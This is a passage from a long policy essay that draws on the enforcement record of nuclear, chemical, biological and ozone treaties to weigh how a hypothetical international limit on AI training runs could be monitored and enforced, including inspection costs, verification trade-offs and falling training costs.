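North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it all in a single batch in 1990. Separated plutonium slowly turns into americium, so a laboratory can estimate when a sample was separated. The IAEA's analyses pointed to several batches, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same work. The IAEA says these contradictions began to appear in July 1992. North Korea therefore had more plutonium than it admitted, but the agency could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

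Waste from the plant might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared buildings that looked like waste stores, which the North Koreans had tried to disguise by planting trees. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, the first the agency had sought at an undeclared site. Its board of member governments backed him within four days. North Korea refused again and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

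On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to comply, but imposed no penalty. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

A year later North Korea began unloading fuel from its working reactor. Inspectors could have measured selected rods to reconstruct the reactor's history and estimate how much plutonium it had made. Blix warned that this chance would disappear "within days" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). North Korea removed the rods so hastily that reconstructing that history became virtually impossible.

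In June 1994 the United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. The Pentagon had prepared plans to bomb the reactor, but North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and promised to dismantle them eventually. In return, the United States would arrange fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea would pay more than half.

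Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two suspect buildings. The United States had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as North Korea made no more. Critics complained that Washington was rewarding North Korea for stopping something it should never have started, though Fischer observes that nobody offered a credible alternative.

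The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that it had already given notice ten years earlier. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council again, but the Council only expressed concern. North Korea separated plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994 and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme.

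### Israel and Pakistan

The United States had far more influence over Israel than over North Korea. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official negotiating the sale of Phantom jets, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant. Rabin thought it meant testing a weapon or announcing one, while Warnke thought having the parts was enough. Each government kept its own interpretation, and the sale went through. Governments that left "training run" undefined could likewise each keep their own interpretation.

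In 1969 senior officials in the new Nixon administration nearly all agreed that an Israeli bomb would endanger American interests, according to Burr and Cohen (2014), who published the declassified papers. The Pentagon wanted to use the undelivered jets as leverage. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, wrote that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, came to think it would be enough if Israel kept its weapons secret. Nixon refused to hold back the jets. He met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone that September, and no known record shows what they agreed.

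In Pakistan's case, American law required a penalty. President Jimmy Carter suspended aid in 1979, after the discovery of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Congress waived the penalty for five years at President Ronald Reagan's request. In 1982 an American envoy told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about its nuclear purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

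In July 1987 American authorities arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy special steel for centrifuges and to bribe a customs official for the export licence. A 1985 law, the Solarz amendment, required the president to cut aid to governments that smuggled such goods out of the United States. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the argument that followed. The head of the government's arms control agency wanted to stop the aid, but the State Department feared that this would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan. Pakistan's president, Zia, had promised to keep uranium enrichment at 5%. When an American diplomat told him that the Kahuta plant had enriched uranium above 90%, he replied that Washington "will have to accept my word".

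Reagan waived the penalties in January 1988. The White House argued that cutting off aid would harm American strategy, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme (Reagan Library, 1988). The United States ended the aid in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan (Dawn). It had known about the Kahuta enrichment plant for more than ten years. The main change was that it needed Pakistan less, and by then Pakistan was too close to a bomb for the loss of aid to stop it.

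Congressman James Leach warned that the mandatory penalties in the Solarz amendment put the government "so much on the spot" that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He suggested cutting only part of the aid. A training agreement whose only penalty was a complete trade embargo might fail in the same way, because no government would want to impose it.

### Enough intelligence, no attractive action

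Other cases were similar. In the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Sokolski reported on a project that compared eight histories of nuclear and missile programmes, with criticism from officials who had worked on them. It concluded that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely why governments failed to act effectively. At least half the time, policymakers who had good evidence ignored it or played it down because they cared more about something else. American agencies, for example, had considerable evidence that Israel had repeatedly deceived American inspectors.

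In other cases, policymakers wanted to stop a programme but concluded, "rightly or wrongly", that "no attractive action was possible" once it was fully under way. This happened with the North Korean, Israeli, Indian and Pakistani programmes. Sokolski recommends acting on early, uncertain evidence while modest steps can still work.

The project attributes quick action in other cases to political circumstances. India had used American heavy water, a material that some reactors need, to make its first bomb. The State Department had denied this, but Congress found out. That embarrassment helps explain why the White House moved quickly against South Korea's programme later in the 1970s.

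Eight cases are too few to show how often governments fail in this way. Sokolski also runs the project's sponsor, a group that campaigns for stronger action against the spread of nuclear weapons. The project left out programmes that nobody noticed, so it probably understates how often missing evidence was to blame. But the declassified papers on Israel and Pakistan support its main finding.

### Inspections that help an attacker

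A government may also refuse the inspections that would reveal a violation, even if it has committed none, because inspectors would also learn where it was weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this to explain why states continue arms races when both sides would be better off agreeing to stay at the same relative strength for less money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain it, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere if that did not also expose its weaknesses.

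Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. A deal saves both the cost of an arms race, and the monitoring state can offer that saving as a reward for restraint. Leaving out a factor that discounts future payoffs, the first state will not cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving, G is the value of succeeding rather than facing punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The term in square brackets is the chance of losing the reward. It includes λ because, in the model, a newly armed state reveals its weapons to get concessions.

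With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 100, G = 400 and k = 10, the right-hand side is 70, so monitoring must catch at least 62.5% of unfinished efforts. A successful AI developer might prefer to use its model quietly, in which case the first λ would drop out of the bracket and monitoring would have to catch at least 87.5%.

A second condition limits how much access inspectors can have. As they see more, the monitoring state learns more about the other's defences, until it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. The two sides can make a deal if that point comes when monitoring catches 90% of efforts, but not if it comes at 50%, because then no level of access can satisfy both.

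Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors who wanted access to his palaces and to the office that organised his personal security. At the time, the CIA had agents in the inspection teams and was trying to overthrow him. His resistance helped convince Washington that he still had forbidden weapons, and that mistaken belief led to the 2003 war.

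In the third period, the Cold War, better equipment helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides later agreed to monitor one factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

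Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, which AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, calls "a political choice". That choice may sometimes be reasonable, since the battleship treaties worked for more than a decade without inspectors.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests depended on how much inspection each side could accept. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

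In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) explained that Washington had already lowered its demand from 12 to 20 inspection visits to eight to ten. He offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. The Soviets believed that an American negotiator had privately offered two to four visits, but the negotiator denied it, and no interpreter had been present. In February 1963 Washington lowered its demand to seven, while Moscow still offered two or three, according to TIME.

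Suppose that 100 tremors a year looked suspicious, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 14% chance of finding at least one of the tests, and seven visits a 31% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But seismology could not determine what chance of detection was high enough. Each government had to decide how much cheating it was willing to risk and how much spying it could tolerate.

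By July 1963 Khrushchev would not agree "even to one single inspection", according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself, but allowed underground tests to continue. Scientists from many countries later spent two decades developing a monitoring system for a complete ban. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force.

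### Better analysis, better spying

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks the problem could be worse for AI. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold and let the other monitor it. Monitors would need to know how many chips a site has, how busy they are and how they exchange data. The same information could reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its intelligence agencies.

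AI makes this trade-off harder because it helps monitors find violations and also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking data. Monitors can store the data and analyse it years later with better systems, so the inspected government has to worry about discoveries that nobody can yet make, and it provides less data as a result. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement cite this doubt when they demand more intrusive checks, which increase the original fear of spying. Daley argues that a technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement less likely.

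The argument is plausible, but no one has tested it on a real AI agreement. The 1987 missile sensor is a counterexample from another field, since it made monitoring both better and safer. Daley wants AI monitoring equipment to do the same by reporting only whether a country is complying and letting that country check the reports. He calls it conjecture whether such equipment could withstand a hostile state.

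*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It rates rules on data centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One of its proposals is a data centre, checked by both sides, that could test confidential information without revealing it to either. Building one would take money and trust well before any agreement existed, so governments that cared little about a limit would probably never find out whether the data centre worked.

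### Who would decide about AI, and how fast

Monitors might suspect that a busy cluster of chips is training a forbidden model, but its owner might refuse to show them the program because it contains trade secrets.

The IAEA's board could find North Korea in breach within months because no member has a veto there, but it could not penalize the country beyond ending its own technical assistance. The Security Council can order all countries to impose sanctions, but only if nine of its 15 members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against. A country must abstain from voting on its own case when the Council is only trying to mediate a dispute, but not when it is voting on sanctions or force, so the United States or China could veto its own punishment.

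An agreement can avoid a Security Council veto by setting the penalty in advance. Under the 2015 Iran deal, for example, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But governments still have to apply the sanctions.

The North Korean case also shows how slowly a dispute can move. The table compares the delays with a 90-day training run.

| Step in the North Korean case | Time since the first contradictions | Consecutive 90-day runs in that time |
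|---|---|---|
| The IAEA's board finds a breach (April 1993) | About 9 months | 3 |
| The Security Council "invites" compliance (May 1993) | About 10 months | 3 |
| The Agreed Framework (October 1994) | About 27 months | 9 |
| The first UN nuclear sanctions (October 2006) | More than 14 years | 57 |

No panel could settle every dispute about the evidence within 90 days. But it could order a pause first and investigate afterwards. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 30,000 H100s costs

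30,000 × $2 × 24 = $1.44 million a day,

or about $20 million for two weeks. An international fund could repay an innocent owner. The price would rise with the size of the site, and a rival might raise false alarms to slow its competitors, so the agreement would also need a penalty for careless accusations. Daley similarly calls for checks during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or a temporary loss of market access.

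### When the violator is a superpower

None of this would compel the United States or China to stop. They are also the most likely to violate a limit on the largest runs, because they have the most chips and the most capable companies. If either cheated, the main penalty would be that the other resumed training too.

The threat to resume training could be enough if a short lead were worth little. A violator caught after 30 days would be about a month ahead if its rival had kept its chips and staff ready. The plan by Scher and colleagues would allow such a quick response because it leaves existing chips intact. But if a month's lead could become permanent dominance, resuming would come too late. Daley accepts that the leading country would then have little reason to agree to monitoring.

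Many Americans also expect China to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argued that Beijing wants AI agreements because American companies would obey them while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies did not. Beijing could hide a project more easily than Washington could. The Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. But that treaty had no inspections, so its failure is a reason to insist on inspections rather than to reject every agreement.

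Superpowers have occasionally corrected violations without being forced to. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States complained for years and made the radar an obstacle to further agreements. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar, which was still unfinished. Diplomacy worked because the Soviet Union wanted something from the United States, but it took six years, and a model that someone has already copied would be much harder to eliminate than an unfinished radar.

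### Companies and investors

American presidents could tolerate or punish Pakistan without hurting any large industry at home. A limit on AI training would stop some of the world's most valuable companies from improving their main product. Chipmakers would lose sales, and investors in data centres would lose part of their expected return. Washington showed how much weight it gives to sales when it approved exports of the H200 chip to China in December 2025.

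Governments would depend on the same companies for enforcement. Daley points out that laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would keep many of the records, and that each has secrets to protect. Disputes over commercial secrets helped defeat an attempt to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) adds that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules.

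However, industry does not always resist. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lets inspectors into their plants, and helped work out its procedures. They made their money from other chemicals, so they had little to lose from a ban on nerve gas. AI companies might similarly accept a rule that spared their existing products and bound their competitors, but many have borrowed billions to win the AI race and would fight a rule that ended it.

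### Unwilling or unable

Those who blame a lack of will can argue that governments never tried as hard as they could, because they thought they could tolerate a few more nuclear powers. Nixon could accept an Israeli bomb as long as it stayed secret. Reagan cared more about defeating the Soviets in Afghanistan than about stopping Pakistan. When the United States pressed its allies South Korea and Taiwan hard, it stopped their weapons programs. A government that believed an AI system might kill its own citizens would have a much stronger motive than Nixon or Reagan did, and might make sacrifices that they refused to make.

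The opposing case is that even nuclear weapons, the most frightening technology leaders had ever faced, did not make governments willing to do what enforcement required. In 1994, American officials risked a war over North Korea's nuclear program but settled for a freeze, because every way of forcing the country to disarm might have killed many thousands of South Koreans. The danger from AI is more disputed than the danger from a bomb, and the expected profits are far larger. On this view, governments would be even less likely to act against a training run than they were against North Korea's plutonium program.

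Pakistan is the best evidence that governments fail to act because they are unwilling. The United States had the information, the legal authority and the aid to withhold, and it applied the penalty once the Afghan war was no longer an obstacle. North Korea after 1993 is the best evidence that governments are sometimes unable to act, since the United States was willing but had only terrible options. The two explanations are connected, because each year that Washington put off pressing Pakistan left the United States with fewer ways to stop the Pakistani bomb.

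With AI, whether governments act on a violation probably depends on who the violator is. Political will matters most when the violator relies on American chips and protection, because Washington could probably stop such a country if it chose to. Neither the United States nor China has an acceptable way to force the other to halt, however determined it is, so a limit on those two would last only as long as both governments preferred it to a race.

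## How large past enforcement has been

The objection that states have never enforced anything at this scale is hard to judge without measuring the scale. We can compare how many sites are inspected, how many inspectors there are, their budget, how many parties could cheat, and how much money everyone gives up by complying. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on ozone-depleting gases allow a rough comparison. The nuclear record is the longest and best studied.

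### Fewer nuclear states than officials expected

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) recounts that he thought many more could follow because the cost of making the weapons might fall "by a factor of 2 to 5". A month later Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s (*The President's News Conference*, 1963).

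Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China, Israel, India and South Africa built a bomb, but only China and Israel did so within the ten years his forecast covered, and South Africa later scrapped its weapons. Later forecasters were just as gloomy. After China's first test in 1964, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Lyndon Johnson, warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". In 1975 the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build nuclear explosives, but only Pakistan and South Africa ever did.

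Enforcement explains at most part of the difference between 25 and nine. Yusuf argues that early forecasters focused too much on which countries could build a bomb and too little on which wanted one. McNamara rated the motivation of five of his eight countries as low or unclear. American intelligence did better when it assessed countries one at a time, and *Learning to Predict Proliferation* found those assessments highly accurate by the 1960s.

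Kennedy's warning was also conditional. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 "unless we are successful", so the warning could have turned out false because people acted on it. His forecast during the 1960 election campaign had no such condition. He said then that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Five countries had tested a bomb by that date.

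### Why later bomb projects went badly

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, counts 17 projects by governments that had firmly decided to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria never built a bomb, and Iran's project was unresolved.

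One would expect the opposite, since much of the science had become public by the 1970s. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Leaving out Iran, ten of 16 projects succeeded. If those ten successes had fallen at random among the 16, the probability that all seven early projects would be among them is

C(10,7) ÷ C(16,7) = 120 ÷ 11,440 ≈ 1%,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The 17-year average is much shakier. It comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years by Hymans's dates.

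Hymans mainly blames bad management. A bomb project needs many scientists and engineers to do careful work for years, and they do it best when their superiors leave technical decisions to them. Rulers of states with weak institutions find it easy to interfere, and those who want the bomb most interfere most. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013) explains that Saddam Hussein's cousin Hussein Kamel took over Iraq's programme in May 1987, abruptly switched it to centrifuges and frightened the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and never got a bomb.

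China's project succeeded because its head, General Nie Rongzhen, valued expertise above political loyalty. It produced a bomb in nine years, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that a merely competent manager would have failed, because the Cultural Revolution would have begun before the project finished and sent its scientists to work on pig farms. He rules out poverty as the main reason nuclear projects fail, since the countries that failed had higher average incomes than those that succeeded.

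In *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (2012), an interview in The Diplomat, Hymans grants that export controls and inspections have had some effect in recent years, but points out that they were feeble until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. This is a good argument against giving inspectors most of the credit, but a weaker one against crediting other kinds of pressure. American threats made South Korea cancel its reprocessing plant in 1976, and three more of the six failed projects ended after a war (Iraq), an air strike (Syria) or negotiations with Britain and the United States (Libya). In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Matthew Fuhrmann similarly wanted more attention to rival explanations, and Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that meddling leaders had caused the failures.

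Outside pressure may also have determined which governments kept trying to build a bomb. Sweden, West Germany, Japan and Australia had the kind of institutions that Hymans thinks a bomb project needs, but none of them built one. Many such countries risked losing American protection and, as Miller argued, had civilian reactors that made them easier to monitor and punish. The governments that went ahead after 1970 were more often isolated and badly run. Pressure and mismanagement probably worked together, since a project that drags on for 15 years gives foreign governments more time to stop it.

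Asterisk gives even more weight to a norm, because most governments came to think that nuclear weapons had little military or political value for them. Whatever the causes, the United States and its partners have had to threaten, sanction or attack only about ten governments over nuclear weapons in half a century. An AI limit would need similar voluntary restraint to keep the number that low. Enforcers could not rely on mismanagement, because the companies that train frontier models employ experienced specialists and let them make technical decisions.

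### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and uses inspectors to check that members destroy them. Eight countries declared stockpiles totaling about 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012 by years, and neither suffered a serious penalty. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stayed at the destruction plants while they operated, so continuous international monitoring has a precedent, though only at a few sites at a time.

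Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had removed them from the country by the following June. But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that the OPCW suspected there were more than 100 chemical weapons sites in Syria, compared with the 27 Assad had declared.

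Inspectors thus confirmed the destruction of nearly everything that governments had declared, but they missed part of what Syria had not declared, much as inspectors in Iraq had missed undeclared activity in the 1980s. Members also have a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, but none has ever requested one. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another, and the accused cannot refuse it and may get only 12 hours' notice, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Governments may fear that a search would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused would demand one in return.

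### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the plant.

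Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. Tens of thousands of people had largely kept the secret for more than 15 years, which suggests that relying on whistleblowers alone is risky.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the treaty. They are probably right, but adding inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet programme. The Soviet government was refusing inspections on its territory in other arms talks at the time, so it might not have signed a stricter treaty.

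### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to end its production, with the last national deadlines in 2010. The protocol has no international inspectors. Each government reports its own production, and scientists measure the regulated gases in the air.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain a rise that large, so somebody was probably making the gas again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another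 team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

The Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. Between 2018 and 2019, world emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, back to roughly their level before the rise.

The CFC-11 record is more encouraging than those for chemical and biological weapons, because a violation was discovered and stopped without sanctions or force. The offenders were small companies, and the government with power over them wanted to keep to the agreement. If Washington and Beijing both wanted a training limit, they could deal with their own companies in the same way. But CFC-11 drifts across borders and stays in the air for decades, whereas a training run gives off nothing similar. About six years also passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its publication, long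 enough for 24 consecutive 90-day training runs. And scientists never found the source of much of the increase, because few parts of the world have monitoring stations close enough.

### The treaties side by side

The table compares the treaties with a limit on training. The IAEA's site count is the figure it reported for 2024. The other staff, site and budget figures are rough recent values, and the numbers of possible cheats are guesses.

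| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Ozone | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites to watch | Over 1,300 | About 5,000 chemical plants | No agreed list | A few dozen CFC factories in the 1980s | At most about 700 at 10^26 FLOP, or 69,000 at 10^24 |
| International inspectors | About 280 | 100 to 200 | None | None | None yet |
| Annual budget | €160 million | €80 million | $2 million | $320 million, mainly to help poorer countries comply | None yet |
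| Able to cheat | At least two dozen states | Most states with a chemical industry | Most states with modern laboratories | Hundreds of companies | Dozens of companies and states at 10^26, thousands at 10^24 |
| Commercial value given up each year | Little | Little | Little | About $7 billion in today's money | $43 billion if Nvidia's data centre sales fell by a tenth |

Nobody has counted the sites that a training limit would cover, but the supply of chips sets a maximum. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 of them for 90 days, so no more than about 700 sites could each have done one. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 320, which raises the maximum to about 69,000 sites. The true numbers were lower because the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, though the world has bought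 many more chips since.

At the higher limit, inspectors would have fewer sites to watch than the IAEA does, but would have to watch each one much more closely. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days per site. The OPCW inspects about 240 chemical plants a year, so the average plant is inspected about once every 20 years.

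Nuclear inspectors can limit their visits because most countries are years away from a bomb. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency estimates the time a state would need to obtain enough material for a weapon by each possible route. The agency classes any time up to two years as "near term" and inspects the shortest routes most often. Every large AI data centre would be in the most urgent class by that standard, since its owner could finish a forbidden training run in three months.

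Suppose each site needed one inspector on duty around the clock. Allowing for shifts and holidays, that takes about five people. Seven hundred sites would need 3,500 inspectors, about 12 times as many as the IAEA has. At an assumed cost of $300,000 each, they would cost

3,500 × $300,000 ≈ $1 billion a year.

That would be far more than states spend on inspectors under any of these treaties, but many governments run larger agencies. By the same calculation, 69,000 sites would need 345,000 inspectors and more than $100 billion a year. Remote sensors could greatly reduce both figures if inspectors could trust them. Without such sensors, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need an inspection system unlike any that states have built.

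### What restraint would cost the industry

The weapons treaties cost private companies very little. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are still allowed to build nuclear power stations, and chemical and drug companies had almost no lawful market for nerve gas or anthrax weapons.

The ozone treaty is the only one of the four that required companies to give up a profitable product. In the late 1980s DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and sold roughly $600 million worth a year, about 2% of its revenue. That suggests a world market of about $2.4 billion, or $7 billion in today's money. DuPont at first opposed strict controls. It later supported a phase-out and sold substitutes to many of the same customers, so the loss was much smaller than its earlier CFC sales.

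Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, Xinhua reported in November, and about 93% of it came from data centres. At that rate the company takes in the IAEA's yearly safeguards budget in less than four hours. The cost of inspectors is therefore a minor obstacle, and a small levy on chips could pay for them. Lost sales are a much larger obstacle. Nvidia's data centre business brings in about $430 billion a year at the current pace. A training limit that reduced this by a tenth would mean $43 billion a year in lost sales, about six times the entire CFC market.

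Governments have often made their own companies give up some business, but no arms control treaty has required an industry this large to stop improving its main product. That requirement would be the main new element in the scale of AI control under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and under a limit of 10^24 the number of sites would be new as well.

A training limit could still cost less than Nvidia's sales suggest, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and running those models also takes chips. Unlike chipmakers, AI developers might even save money if the limit applied to their competitors too, since each now spends billions on training partly to keep up with the others.

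Governments have also made sacrifices that can't be measured in money. Sweden and South Korea gave up nuclear weapons programs that some of their leaders thought essential to national survival. Compared with that, $43 billion a year is a modest sacrifice for the world economy, but governments would have to overrule companies worth trillions of dollars to make it, which Sweden and South Korea did not have to do.

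## How falling costs multiply possible violators

Dozens of companies and states might be able to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP today, and that number will grow. Each year it costs less to train a model to any given level of capability, so more companies, universities and governments can afford to do it, which makes enforcement harder. People often confuse this trend with the rising cost of the most advanced models, which makes enforcement easier.

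### The frontier and everything behind it

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending includes running models for customers as well as training them. Few organisations can spend so much, so there are few possible violators at the frontier.

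Matching an older model is much easier than building the most advanced one. Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Suppose a frontier run costs $1 billion today. If costs at the frontier kept rising 3.5-fold a year, the most advanced run would cost about $43 billion in three years. If the cost of repeating an old result fell fourfold a year, matching today's result would by then cost about $16 million.

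### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same test score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the saving at roughly three- to fourfold a year. More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess of tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but says the guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the saving might be 60-fold. A commenter on LessWrong called that an overestimate but also thought threefold was too low.

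The estimates vary widely because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and because benchmarks stop being useful before anyone can follow a trend for long. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Other evidence suggests a slower rate. An earlier study had concluded that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with each of that period's main innovations removed in turn. In these small runs, the innovations could together account for less than a hundredfold improvement, or about 1.5-fold a year. The gains were greater in larger runs. Replacing an older design with the Transformer, which today's chatbots use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26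 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a 2.23-fold improvement a year at 10^23 FLOP.

If small training runs gain least from new ideas, small violators will catch up more slowly than the headline figures suggest. But the experiments only went up to 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the level at which MIRI's proposal would ban training, so enforcers would be unwise to count on this slower pace.

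Improvement in chips is easier to measure. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, although nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Scher and Thiergart use 30% a year.

### Copying instead of inventing

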